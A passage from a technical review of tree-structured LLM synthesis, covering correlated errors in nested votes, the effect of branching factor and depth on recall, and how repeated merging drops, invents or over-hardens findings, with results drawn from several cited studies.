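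Real leaves could follow this pattern for about one step. Putting copies of one model under the same first-level node, and different models in different branches, would lower the correlation from about 0.8 to about 0.4. After that, there is little reason to expect a further fall, because using models from different families changes the measured correlation so little. A designer who measures ρ between leaves and uses it at every level will therefore overestimate the benefit of depth.

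### What shared errors do to majority votes

For votes, ρ alone doesn't determine the result. If the 81 calls from the earlier example are each right 60% of the time, ρ = 0.5 and flips are ignored, Liu and colleagues' recursion gives the tree of threes an accuracy of 73%, which approaches 100% as more levels are added. In two other original calculations, with the same accuracy per call and the same correlation between all leaves, the tree's accuracy levels off below 100%.

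In one case, all 81 leaves cast a common vote on half the questions and vote independently on the rest. The flat vote is then right 78% of the time and the tree of threes 75%, and no number of leaves can raise either above 80%. The constant-ρ recursion slightly underestimates the tree's accuracy at four levels and overestimates it from the sixth level on.

In the other case, each call is right 86% of the time on 64% of the questions, but only 14% of the time on the rest. On those harder questions, adding votes makes the majority answer more likely to be wrong. Every tree of the 81 votes, wide or narrow, is right about 64% of the time, which is also the highest accuracy that voting can reach. Sibling correlation in the tree of threes rises from 0.5 to 0.79 to 0.97 at successive levels, much as it does for averages.

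Kohli's panel allows a rough check of both models. Its judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. With nine voters and the measured correlation of 0.391, the common-vote model predicts a majority accuracy of at least 79%, and the version with traps predicts about 75%. The actual majority accuracy was 72%. One panel can't establish which kind of dependence is typical, but the common-vote model was too optimistic here even for a single level of voting.

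### Which leaves should share a node

Grouping by model can help when nodes only count votes. Suppose nine calls consist of five to model A, two to B and two to C. Calls to the same model always agree, and each model is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. In a flat majority vote, A's five votes always win, so the answer is right 90% of the time. If each model's calls share a node, every model gets one vote at the root and accuracy rises to 97.2%. A flat vote is usually more accurate than a tree, but here it counts duplicate votes separately. If each vote were labeled with its model, the root could correct for this without a tree.

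Grouping matters much less if each model is called the same number of times. In an example with three calls to each of three models, each call is 60% accurate, and errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a model and none between models. Grouping the calls by model gives 68.2% accuracy, while putting one call from each model under every node gives 67.6%.

For averages over equal groups, the choice doesn't affect the root's error at all. Bertalanič and Fortuna derive the effective size of a team with correlation ρ_W within groups and ρ_B between them. For G equal groups of n agents, it is

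N_eff = N/(1 + (n − 1)·ρ_W + (N − n)·ρ_B)

With Chen's correlations of 0.80 between calls to the same model and 0.42 between calls to different models, nine calls split evenly among three models are worth 1.76 independent votes, however they are grouped into nodes. If each node averages three calls to one model, the correlation between nodes is 0.48. If each node averages one call to each model, its output is more accurate, but the correlation between nodes rises to 0.89. A low correlation between upper nodes therefore does not prove that the whole tree holds more independent evidence.

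Mixing is better when a node can act on disagreement, for example by reopening an incident file. Gorbett and colleagues measure the share of the more accurate reader's errors that disagreement exposes:

exposed share = 1 − (chance that both are wrong)/(smaller error rate)

If two readers are each wrong 10% of the time, disagreement between them exposes 18% of one reader's errors when the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.80, and 52% when ρ = 0.42. A node that receives verdicts only from copies of one model would therefore get far fewer disagreements to warn it of errors than a node that receives verdicts from a mixture of models. If the verdicts are grouped by model and only combined at a higher node, the details needed to settle a disagreement may be gone by then.

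Grouping similar source material raises the separate problem of whether a model's errors on different documents are linked, since each leaf reads different ones. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when it drew each answer independently. Links appeared when a whole pass through the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. For 10,000 incident reports, separate seeds and varied examples could keep some accidental errors from spreading across the leaves.

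That result doesn't rule out a constant bias. If a model always mistakes a leaking seal for a leaking valve, its error doesn't vary between passes, so a test that looks for variation can't detect it. Grouping all the reports labelled as valve leaks under one node would then give that node hundreds of reports with the same mistake and none that contradict it. Spreading the reports over many nodes wouldn't correct the mistake either, and would send it up several branches. A more useful arrangement keeps similar reports together but has a different model reread a sample of the original files, so that the node receives some evidence that doesn't come from the biased model.

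## Experiments that change the branching factor or the depth

To predict how many findings a tree delivers, a designer needs to know how much one merge keeps at each width and how the losses add up across levels. Chen and colleagues measured both while building MemForest, a memory system for chat agents that stores short facts the agent has learned and keeps trees of summaries above them.

In tests on 30 groups of facts, a single summary call kept at least 95% of the facts when given up to about 16, and a smaller share when given more. In tests of whole trees over 56 histories, the root summary kept the largest share of the leaf facts with a branching factor of b = 10, both for trees of 200 facts and for trees of 1,200.

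Ten beats sixteen even though sixteen is still in the safe range and needs one level fewer in both trees. If a sixteen-way merge keeps exactly 95% at every level, ten-way merges need to keep more than 96.6% to win in the smaller tree and more than 96.2% to win in the larger one. A difference of less than two percentage points per merge can move the peak, so the result is best read as "around ten".

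The peak stayed in place when the tree grew sixfold, as the yield model predicts. The peak is harder to reconcile with a power law for retention, because under that law no tree delivers more than the flat one. For these facts and summarisers, retention seems to stay high over a limited range and then drop.

The peak may also depend on how short the summaries are. MemForest's prompts set a limit of 200 or 250 words per summary. If the tests of branching factor used the same limit, a root summary covering 1,200 facts had about one word for every five or six facts, and no branching factor could have brought its recall near 95%. The tests would then show which branching factor works best when summaries are short. The summarisers were Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-4B, both small open models, and a stronger model might handle more than 16 inputs.

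### One call against a stored tree

A second MemForest experiment directly compares a flat summary with a tree. Chen and colleagues wrote 499 requests of the form "what happened to this person between these dates", covering periods from one chat session to a whole history. One method summarised all the facts from the period in a single call. The other merged up to 25 summaries already stored in the tree for that period, also in a single call. Both used the same model, prompt and word limit.

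For periods of up to four sessions, the two methods recalled the same number of facts. At eight sessions, the flat call recalled 58% and the tree 64%. On full histories, the flat call's recall fell to 18% and the tree's to 42%. Because the word limit was the same, the flat call must have dropped many facts that the answer had room for.

A third method built a new tree of summaries for each request. It was up to 3.2 times slower than using the stored summaries and read up to 30 times as many tokens. With four or more sessions, it also recalled fewer facts than the stored tree, so merging in levels doesn't by itself guarantee good recall.

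The tree's shape made little difference for questions that a few facts can answer. Chen and colleagues tested a version of MemForest that had no summaries, only the same facts in chronological order, and its accuracy stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the full system. In both versions, a search can go straight to the stored facts, so details lost from the summaries don't matter.

### How accuracy falls as one call reads more

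The case for narrow nodes rests on models doing worse with longer inputs. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, measured this on two artificial tasks. In one, the model looks up the value stored under a given key in a long list. In the other, it finds, say, the second-smallest number in a long list. The table shows the share of correct answers when a single call reads everything:

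| Task | Model | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a key | GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 86% | 60% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| Finding a number | GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 54% | 33% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 71% | 54% | 37% | 11% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 55% | 39% | 9% |

Llama and GPT-4o mini look equally good at lookups up to 16,000 tokens, but their performance differs greatly at 128,000. Finding a number requires comparing many entries, which is closer to what a merging node does, and all three models get worse at it well before they reach their limits. These models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform, though the difference between the tasks may well persist.

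*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) reports an even larger difference between tasks for a single model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b. In a pilot, the model solved arithmetic word problems after reading up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. It got 5.5% of the answers wrong without the prose and 6.0% with the most prose, which is no detectable change. But at the longest length it left out the required answer line in 25.5% of responses, up from none. The number was still correct in 47 of those 51 responses.

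In the main experiment, the same model kept a running balance through a long ledger, where each step could depend on earlier transactions. It failed on 2.7% of steps when the context held fewer than 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it held more than 36,000. The two experiments used different serving systems, so their exact failure rates aren't comparable, but the difference is large enough to matter.

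A merging node must use all of its inputs, so the ledger is probably a better guide to its behaviour than the irrelevant prose. The missing answer lines also matter for trees, because a node may report a correct finding in a format that the node above it can't use. Anchan and Sen expect repeating the format instruction next to the question to help, but they didn't test this.

### Where a split can lose accuracy

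Smaller inputs help the calls at the bottom, but splitting brings losses of its own. Xu and colleagues separate three sources of error: links between chunks that no single chunk reveals, mistakes in merging, and mistakes in reading the chunks. They define each one by imagining perfect versions of the notes and the merger:

- *task fidelity* = (score of the best possible merger with perfect notes)/(perfect score)
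- *merging fidelity* = (score of the real merger with perfect notes)/(score of the best possible merger with perfect notes)
- *reading fidelity* = (score of the real merger with real notes)/(score of the real merger with perfect notes)

When the three fidelities are multiplied together, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the real system's score as a share of a perfect one. If the fidelities are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, the system gets 68% of a perfect score. Their logarithms add up, which makes the fidelities easy to compare in theory. In practice, Xu and colleagues can't observe them separately because they have no perfect notes, so they infer which loss dominates from how the final score changes with chunk size.

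Task fidelity depends on what the notes have to contain. For example, when the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list and each call returns only the smallest number in its chunk, the answer is lost if the two smallest numbers are in the same chunk. If each call returns its two smallest numbers, the merger can always find the answer, and the same instruction works at every level of a deeper tree. Xu and colleagues have a separate planner model write such instructions. On number finding and one set of reading questions, its prompts gave clearly better results than simple hand-written ones.

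Xu and colleagues also prove that a split system does better than a single call beyond some input length if two conditions hold. The single call's loss, measured as −ln(fidelity), must grow faster than linearly with input length, and each extra chunk must add at most a fixed amount of loss to the split system. Doubling the text then at most about doubles the split system's loss but more than doubles the single call's.

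In the table above, the single calls roughly meet this condition at the longest inputs. Going from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens more than doubles the loss in four of the five cases with any loss, and raises it by 80% in the fifth, GPT-4o on number finding. But on some tasks the condition can't hold indefinitely. On a question with four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, so its loss never exceeds ln 4, or about 1.39. The theorem is therefore a reason to look for a crossover, but it doesn't guarantee one at lengths used in practice.

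### Two pieces or a hundred and twenty-eight

Xu and colleagues then split inputs of 128,000 tokens into equal chunks of between 1,000 and 64,000 tokens. One call read each chunk, and a single manager call merged all the notes. In the terms used here, every tree has one merging level, and the chunk size sets the branching factor. Chunks of 1,000 tokens give the manager 128 notes to merge, and chunks of 64,000 give it two. The next table compares one call on the whole input with the best split for each task:

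| Task | GPT-4o mini, one call | GPT-4o mini, best split (pieces) | Llama 3.1 70B, one call | Llama 3.1 70B, best split (pieces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a key | 0.60 | 1.00 (4 or 8) | 0.15 | 1.00 (4 or 8) |
| Finding a number | 0.11 | 0.55 (4 or 32) | 0.09 | 0.57 (8) |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 (4) | 0.56 | 0.63 (8) |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 (16) | 0.23 | 0.46 (32) |
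| Summarising a book | 0.13 | 0.15 (8 or 32) | 0.19 | 0.28 (16) |
| Naming a hidden speaker | 0.19 | 0.18 (4) | 0.18 | 0.17 (2) |

The scores are accuracies, except for open questions and summaries, where they measure overlap with a reference text. Splitting helped both models on the first five tasks. On number finding, both models scored higher with splitting than GPT-4o, the stronger model, which scored 0.33 when it read the whole list in one call.

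The last task, working out which character in a script has had their name removed, needs clues from conversations throughout the script. Splitting the script did not improve scores at any chunk size. Llama's score fell from 0.17 with two pieces to 0.04 with 128.

Xu and colleagues classify key lookup as a task in which hardly any of the losses matter, but whether that holds depends on the chunk size. The split versions nearly always scored above 0.9, while Llama scored 0.15 on the full input, which shows that reading errors can be severe in a single call.

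The best number of pieces ranges from 2 to 32 in the table. A third model, Qwen2.5 72B, did best at finding numbers when there were 64 pieces. Some of this variation may be noise. On the multiple-choice questions, as the number of pieces fell from 128 to two, Llama's score went from 0.15 to 0.36, 0.46, 0.33, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.31. Because the scores fall and rise again and have no error bars, they don't show which of two neighbouring sizes is better, but they do suggest that 128 pieces were too many.

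That may be because a chunk of 1,000 tokens contains too little context for its reader, or because the manager can't handle 128 notes at once. Smaller chunks give each reader less context and the manager more notes. Merging the same 128 notes in two levels would separate the two explanations and directly test depth, but Xu and colleagues' system has only one manager. Their results therefore support splitting long inputs more strongly than they support any particular tree for combining the notes.

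MemForest offers some evidence that small leaves don't have to be a problem. When its first step extracted facts from chat transcripts two conversational turns at a time, the facts covered every passage that the test questions depended on. Recall fell once calls included more than eight turns, and calls that included a whole session covered only 55% of the passages. One turn per call gave no better recall than two and used 13% more tokens per fact. But facts in a chat are often complete within a couple of turns, which isn't true of clues to a hidden speaker.

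A short trial can be enough to choose a chunk size. Xu and colleagues tried every size on a few random documents for each of three models, on open questions and on summaries. With ten documents per size, the chosen size scored as well as the best one from a full search in five of the six cases, but with three documents it did so in only one.

### Merging in pairs

*IOAgent* (Egersdoerfer, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) uses the smallest possible branching factor, merging two texts at a time. It diagnoses why programs on supercomputers read and write files slowly. It typically writes 13 partial diagnoses, each with references to research papers, and merges them in pairs until one report is left. Merging 13 diagnoses this way takes 12 calls on four levels, compared with one call for a flat merge.

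To justify the extra calls, Egersdoerfer and colleagues show a single example in which Llama-3-70B merged four diagnoses both pairwise and in one step. The pairwise tree kept the main points of each diagnosis and the useful references. The one-step merge lost the references, the warning about files being read out of order, the detail about small gaps between accesses, and the advice to use a specific software library.

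The example also shows the difference between repeated answers and different findings. Two of the four diagnoses reported that the program jumped around within files too often, and both kinds of merging kept this point. Only one diagnosis mentioned the small gaps, and the one-step merge dropped them. The cracked weld from the incident reports could be dropped in the same way.

One hand-picked example without scores can't show how often this happens. Egersdoerfer and colleagues say existing models can't reliably merge more than two diagnoses. That sounds too strong next to MemForest's result with 16 facts, but the tasks differ. Each diagnosis in *IOAgent* contains several points, and the model merging them has to remove repetition, settle contradictions and decide which references belong to which claim. The system scored well overall against two other diagnostic tools, but that comparison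 doesn't test the merging step separately.

### Changing the widths at a fixed depth

The other way to test a tree's shape is to fix its depth and change how much it branches at each level. Gao, Shah and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Papers to Panoramas* with a tree of 10,000 scientific papers, sorted into four levels of clusters with a written summary for each cluster. To test a tree, they gave a model a paper's title and abstract and let it choose one branch at a time from the root down. A trial counted as a success only if the model reached that paper.

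| Clusters per level, from the top down | Papers per bottom cluster, on average | Right paper found |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 30, 150, 625 | 16 | 45.2% |
| 6, 40, 276, 1,250 | 8 | 43.7% |
| 6, 60, 500, 2,500 | 4 | 43.5% |

Quadrupling the number of bottom clusters made almost no difference. Each result comes from one run, and repeated runs in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so the test could easily miss a difference of several points.

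The number of successive choices seems to matter more than how the branches are distributed. In the main experiment, the model chose the right top-level branch 85.8% of the time. Five choices in a row (four clusters, then the paper), each with an 85% chance of being right, would all be right 44% of the time, close to the observed rate. A shallower tree would need fewer choices, but each would be between more options. Gao and colleagues used three levels for 2,000 papers and four for 10,000, but didn't compare depths on the same collection.

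Gao and colleagues did compare their tree, whose widest node had 26 branches, with two existing hierarchies that have much wider nodes. OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, had a node with 313 branches, and the model found the right paper in the catalogue 20.4% of the time. A hierarchy built by another automatic method, TaxoAdapt, had a node with 1,405 branches and scored 37.9%. Both hierarchies also describe and group papers differently from Gao and colleagues' tree, so width may have little to do with the gap between their scores and that tree's. The test also measures only whether summaries lead the model to the right paper, which they can do without preserving any of its findings.

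### Predicting when a chain should be split

Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment is the only one of these studies to predict a crossover from separate measurements. It tests a chain rather than a tree. Each agent processes some transactions, then writes a note and hands over to a fresh agent, so no agent merges the work of several others. The trade-off is similar, however, because longer stretches of work fill an agent's context and shorter ones require more handoffs.

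Let h be the loss from one handoff and λ the extra loss per step for each token in the context, both measured as −ln(chance of success). If each step adds k tokens and an agent does m steps before handing over, its context holds about k·m/2 extra tokens on average. The part of the loss per step that depends on m is then

λ·k·m/2 + h/m

Setting the derivative to zero gives

m = √(2h/(λ·k))

The formula applies to long tasks in which loss rises linearly with context. If added context doesn't increase loss, λ is zero, and a single agent should do everything.

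When the curve levels off instead, splitting a task into the shortest possible pieces can be worse than not splitting it, while slightly longer pieces are better. In one numerical example from the paper, a handoff after every step is never better than no handoffs, however long the task. A handoff after every second step is better for all tasks of 28 steps or more, because each handoff then allows two steps with a nearly empty context.

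For the experiment, gpt-oss-20b processed ledgers in which each transaction added about 400 tokens. Some transactions referred to an earlier one only by its number, so the amount had to come from the context or the handoff note. The single agent kept everything in one conversation, and the split system changed agents every five transactions. Anchan and Sen measured the rise in failures from runs of the single agent and the cost of a handoff from a separate set of 100 ledgers. From these they predicted how often each system would get every scored step right:

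| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The scores leave out percentage fees, because a mistake in the balance makes every later fee wrong. Judged by the final balance alone, the split system also did better at all three lengths, by 64% to 49%, 18% to 4% and 10% to 0%. At 100 transactions it read 0.2 million input tokens against the single agent's 2.0 million, because the single agent reread its growing conversation at every step.

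The predictions are good, but the test is easier than it looks. The predicted crossover was at 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range from 6 to 27, and the shortest ledger had 20, so no run tested whether the single agent wins on short ledgers. The inputs to the prediction came from separate measurements, but Anchan and Sen chose how to analyse the data, including leaving out fees, after all the runs were complete.

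The formula gave about 4.8 steps as the best length for a stretch of work, close to the five that Anchan and Sen had chosen beforehand. They didn't test other lengths, and their estimate of the loss from a handoff was very uncertain, at 0.036 with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18. At the upper end of that interval, the formula would give about 11 steps.

### Whether task, model or summary length sets the best width

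The best branching factor in these experiments ranges from 2 to 64, partly because the papers count different things. MemForest's limit of 16 refers to single facts. Each leaf in its trees of chat sessions contains several facts, so Chen and colleagues chose b = 3 to keep the number of facts per call in the same range. They report no test of root recall for this choice, but counting findings instead of inputs seems sensible. It would also explain some of the difference between MemForest and *IOAgent*, whose diagnoses contain several points each.

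On this view, a node near the root may need fewer inputs than one at the bottom, because each summary it reads covers more findings. MemForest's tests of branching factor couldn't reveal such a pattern, because each tree had one limit on children per node that applied at every level.

Summary length probably also matters. In the ledger experiment, each handoff lost 0.077 with a 137-token note, 0.036 with a 183-token note and 0.015 with a 255-token note. With these losses, the formula gives best stretches of about seven, five and three steps between handoffs. If longer notes lose less, it makes sense to hand over more often, and by analogy richer summaries would favour narrower and deeper trees. This is still a hypothesis, because the uncertainty in the losses is larger than the differences between them.

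Lengthening only the root summary had no clear effect in MemForest. Chen and colleagues rewrote 313 roots with targets of 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens, then answered 40 questions from the root summaries alone. The scores were 19, 22, 19 and 18. The model didn't follow the targets closely, so the average length only doubled, from 111 to 219 tokens. About two thirds of the roots were directly above the facts, which makes this a weak test of deep trees.

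Wider nodes should suit better models, since GPT-4o could look up a key in 128,000 tokens without error where Llama mostly failed. But the best width may grow more slowly than one would expect as models improve. In Anchan and Sen's formula, λ, the rate at which accuracy falls with context, is under a square root, so a model whose accuracy falls a quarter as fast should work in stretches only twice as long. If merging follows a similar rule, a tree tuned for a 2025 model wouldn't become badly tuned as soon as a better model appears.

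The task can matter more than either of these. Splitting made no difference to finding stored facts in MemForest, helped a lot with finding numbers and didn't help with naming a hidden speaker. These tasks all involve different findings or steps that depend on one another. None of the experiments varies the shape of a tree whose leaves answer the same question, so they don't test the predictions about nested votes and flipped verdicts.

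For the 10,000 incident reports, MemForest's numbers would mean a fairly small branching factor if every detail had to be kept. If each report contains five separate facts, 16 facts is about three reports, and b = 3 needs nine levels. If each node is instead given the company's goal of finding causes of equipment failure, most reports might contribute a single relevant finding, and ten or sixteen reports per node would be reasonable to test first.

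## Experiments on what repeated merging does to summaries

Books were an early test for synthesis trees because they didn't fit into a single model call. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, to summarise whole novels. A typical book became about 200 leaves of roughly 600 tokens each. First-level nodes merged 10 to 13 leaf summaries, higher nodes merged up to eight, and most trees had three merging levels. The model also read earlier summaries from the same level as context for later passages.

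The tree made human feedback practical, because people could judge a short summary against its short input without reading the book. For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated whole-book summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, but its average score was well below that of human-written summaries.

Whole-book ratings were also lower than the ratings for any single step in the tree, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating at each level. People who rated a single step saw only that step's input, so a faithful copy of an earlier mistake counted as correct. Checking each merge against its own input takes little work, but it misses errors made lower in the tree.

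In one example from *Pride and Prejudice*, a passage mentions that someone asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance. The model was given only the passage and wrote that it was a marriage proposal. The last merge also lost information. When a second model answered questions about books and films, its answers scored 21.0 for overlap with the reference answers if it read the root's inputs, and 18.5 if it read the root's summary. Some of that difference is due to length.

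Wu and colleagues suggested letting upper levels consult the original text when their inputs looked confused or contradictory. They didn't try it, partly because their models could read only a little text at once.

### A tree against a running summary

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared a tree with a running summary that GPT-4 updated chunk by chunk, using 100 newly published books that averaged 190,000 tokens. Annotators read only the summaries, marked whatever confused them, and found 840 errors in the running summaries and 353 in the tree's. People or objects that weren't properly introduced affected 7.3% of sentences in the running summaries and 3.7% in the tree's, and missing reasons affected 2.8% and 1.2%. Contradictions affected about 1% in both.

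This method finds only gaps that confuse a reader, so it misses a whole subplot if the summary drops it cleanly. The annotators preferred the running summaries for detail in 83% of comparisons and the tree's in 11%, so the tree's advantage may come partly from leaving more out. Overall, they preferred the tree's summaries by 54% to 44%.

The number of rewrites seems to explain much of the running summary's incoherence. An average book takes about 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens, and at that size 79% of the sentences in Claude 2's running summaries were free of coherence errors. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, a book takes only three, and the share of error-free sentences rose to 91%, the same as for the tree. But coverage can get worse even as coherence improves. For a novel about several generations of a family, the summary made with large chunks left out the first generation entirely.

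Newer models still lose facts from running summaries. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tracks one fact, a user's favourite skincare brand, through summaries by gpt-6-luna. The fact appeared 40% of the way through the text after eight sessions and 93% of the way through after thirty. The next rewrites exceeded their word limit, so the system cut off their ends, which removed the brand.

MemForest (Chen et al.) measured the same problem in MemoryOS, a memory system that rewrites a user profile whenever new information arrives. By the end, the profile had lost 87% of the facts that had ever entered it. About 78% of what the model wrote repeated the previous version. A longer profile kept more facts, but at 8,000 tokens the repetition rose to 93%.

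A tree such as MemForest's avoids this because each node works from its current inputs and never from its own earlier text. *ConCise* (2026) instead adds each round's conclusions to a list and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so loss stops accumulating, but the list grows with every round.

### What a node can notice about the text below it

Merging can introduce three kinds of error. A merged summary might drop the cracked weld from the incident reports (omission), report a crack in a plant that has none (invention), or change "the weld may be cracked" to "the weld is cracked" (loss of a qualification).

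A node can't detect an omission from a summary's text alone. It needs another record, such as a list of report numbers. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, used speakers' names as such a record. They had five models summarise debates in the European Parliament, then reconstructed what each summary attributed to each speaker. When one call read the whole debate, it tended to leave out people who spoke in the middle. Asking for equal attention to all speakers didn't help. Summarising each speech first and then merging the summaries reduced the problem in all five models.

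The summaries still represented left-of-centre parties better, mainly because they left out more of what other parties said, and they were still less faithful to speakers who didn't use English. The tree's benefit may depend on where the splits fall. Cunningham and colleagues split debates by speech, and they cite earlier work by Ravaut and colleagues in which trees helped with scientific papers but did harm in every other domain.

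Summaries can underrepresent minority views even without repeated merging. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarised 1,000 opinions at a time on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives. Every model was worse at representing people who considered their own view a minority one than at representing everyone else.

Filtering out invented facts can make this worse. *RGMem* (2025) describes a memory system that passes a fact upwards only if it occurs often enough, and gives an example in which this rule stops an invented fact at the bottom level. The same rule would stop the cracked weld. Its effect would also depend on the branching factor. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 incident reports mention leaking valves, spread at random, and a node needs two mentions to keep a finding. Only 6% of nodes that read ten reports would keep it, compared with 91% of nodes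 that read a hundred. A filter like this therefore needs wide nodes at the bottom, or similar reports grouped together.

*ReadingMachine* (Morrissey, 2026) looks for omissions directly. The system extracted over 17,500 claims from 152 documents on industrial policy and grouped them into themes before writing anything. It then searched the finished text for "orphans", claims it had left out, and added them. Some orphans remained, and Morrissey hasn't formally compared the method with others. The check also can't find claims that the extraction step missed.

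Invented claims are sometimes noticeable at higher levels of the tree, for example when two summaries contradict each other. A plausible invention that nothing contradicts looks like any other finding, and even checking the source may not reveal it quickly. According to *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark with excerpts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, finding the errors in a summary of a novel requires comparing distant chapters, not just looking up a single passage.

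### How "may" becomes "is"

Lost qualifications are probably the hardest to notice, because the remaining sentence is fluent and nearly true. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of the outputs expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. One radiology report listed lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, but the paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

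The study also repeated the paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one pass and 40% after five. If every pass had affected 20% of the sentences still intact, the total would have been 67%, so later passes did less harm than the first. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first pass. This suggests that assuming a constant loss per level would exaggerate how much depth harms qualifications, since even a flat tree rewrites the text once. However, these models did not have to save space, and a node that must fit ten reports into one may be more likely to drop words like "possibly".

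The way a source words its doubts also affects whether a summary keeps them. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost conversational expressions of doubt more than formal ones. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) cites a study of notes stored by memory systems. Of the notes drawn from hearsay in conversation, 55% no longer showed how well founded the claim was, compared with 7% of those drawn from business email. An engineer's remark in an incident file that a valve "seemed a bit off" would be more likely to be lost than a formal "cause not confirmed".

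Checking a summary against its source is less effective at catching lost uncertainty than at catching invented claims. An ordinary fact check may pass "the weld is cracked" because the source does discuss a cracked weld. Belem and colleagues found that older automatic scorers missed subtle changes in certainty, and even human judges agreed only weakly with one another. Prompts that asked models to preserve certainty reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A more promising approach may be to record certainty in a labelled field instead of in the prose. *Explicit, Not Longer* starts from the hypothesis that models drop a word like "reportedly" because it reads as phrasing, but keep a labelled field because it reads as content. Ordinary code could also check whether a field marked "unconfirmed" was still there after each merge.

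### Giving upper nodes the source text again

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested a version of what Wu and colleagues had left for later. They were concerned that merging amplifies invented details, since each node builds on the mistakes in its inputs. They used two sizes of Llama 3.1 to summarise 151 sets of US court documents and 194 recent books. The models read the text in chunks of 8,000 tokens, or about 17 chunks for an average book, and merged up to 8,000 tokens at a time.

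Alongside the summaries, passages from the source travelled up the tree. Ou and Lapata chose them in three ways:

- *Extract*: a separate program, trained for the purpose, picks the most important sentences.
- *Retrieve*: a keyword search uses the summary as its query and returns the best-matching passages of 100 tokens.
- *Cite*: the model cites passages as it writes the summary, and the most-cited ones go up.

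The *Replace* versions give the node passages instead of summaries, while the *Support* versions give it both. Each level selects from the passages passed up by the level below, so a passage dropped early can't return. Invented content can't enter the passages along the way, but information can be omitted from them as easily as from any summary.

The next table gives two scores for the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters. Consistency measures how well the source supports the summary. Agreement measures how closely the summary's facts match those in an expert's summary, counting both missing and extra facts as mismatches.

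| Method | Court documents: consistency | Court documents: agreement | Books: consistency | Books: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 77.6 | 41.5 | 57.9 | 35.2 |
| Plain merging | 76.3 | 48.2 | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| Plain merging with citations | 82.7 | 47.3 | 59.2 | 38.8 |
| Extract, Replace | 79.9 | 42.7 | 59.7 | 23.5 |
| Extract, Support | 79.0 | 49.7 | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| Retrieve, Replace | 80.3 | 43.8 | 66.7 | 25.4 |
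| Retrieve, Support | 78.8 | 49.8 | 59.3 | 44.3 |
| Cite, Replace | 85.8 | 40.6 | 78.4 | 21.8 |
| Cite, Support | 83.9 | 46.8 | 57.0 | 40.8 |

In the first two rows, plain merging matched the experts much better than one call did, and its consistency was almost the same. With the smaller model, though, consistency fell from 79.3 to 72.9 on court documents and from 60.7 to 55.8 on books. Merging therefore seems to amplify inventions with a weak model, but only slightly with a stronger one. These scores cover only the final summaries, so they don't show at which level an invention entered.

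The comparison also favors the tree because Llama 3.1 accepts at most 128,000 tokens. The average document in both collections was longer than that, so the single call often received truncated text. A current model with a million-token window could process the full text, and the tree's lead in agreement might then shrink or disappear.

Replacing summaries with passages gave the results most consistent with the source, as expected of text assembled from quotations, but the worst agreement. The passages tended to describe one event at length, or some casual dialogue, where a summary would have covered several events. Letting the smaller model merge 32,000 tokens of retrieved passages instead of 8,000 raised agreement on books only from 23.3 to 27.9, still far below the 38.4 it reached with both summaries and passages.

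Giving nodes both kinds of text worked best, but the gain was modest. *Extract, Support* beat plain merging by 1.4 to 3.4 points of agreement across the two models and two collections. *Cite, Support* did worse than plain merging in all four cases, and Ou and Lapata report that the models had difficulty citing accurately. In plain merging with citations, an upper-level citation points to a summary just below it rather than to the source, so tracing a claim back means following a chain of citations, any of which could be wrong.

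Ou and Lapata also checked every claim in the larger model's summaries of one romance novel:

| Method | Correct | Contradicts the book | Not in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract, Support | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Plain merging | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| One call | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Plain merging with citations | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Extract, Replace | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

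The percentages in the first two rows would fit summaries with 22 or 44 claims each, so the gap between them would be three or six claims. Encouragingly, source passages reduced both kinds of false claim, but we can't tell from one book how reliable the effect is.

*SPD-RAG* has since adopted the idea for answering questions, and describes it as replacing intermediate summaries with source text, the variant with the worst agreement here. That variant may suit *SPD-RAG* better, because it is easier to pick the right passages for a specific question than for a summary of a whole book.

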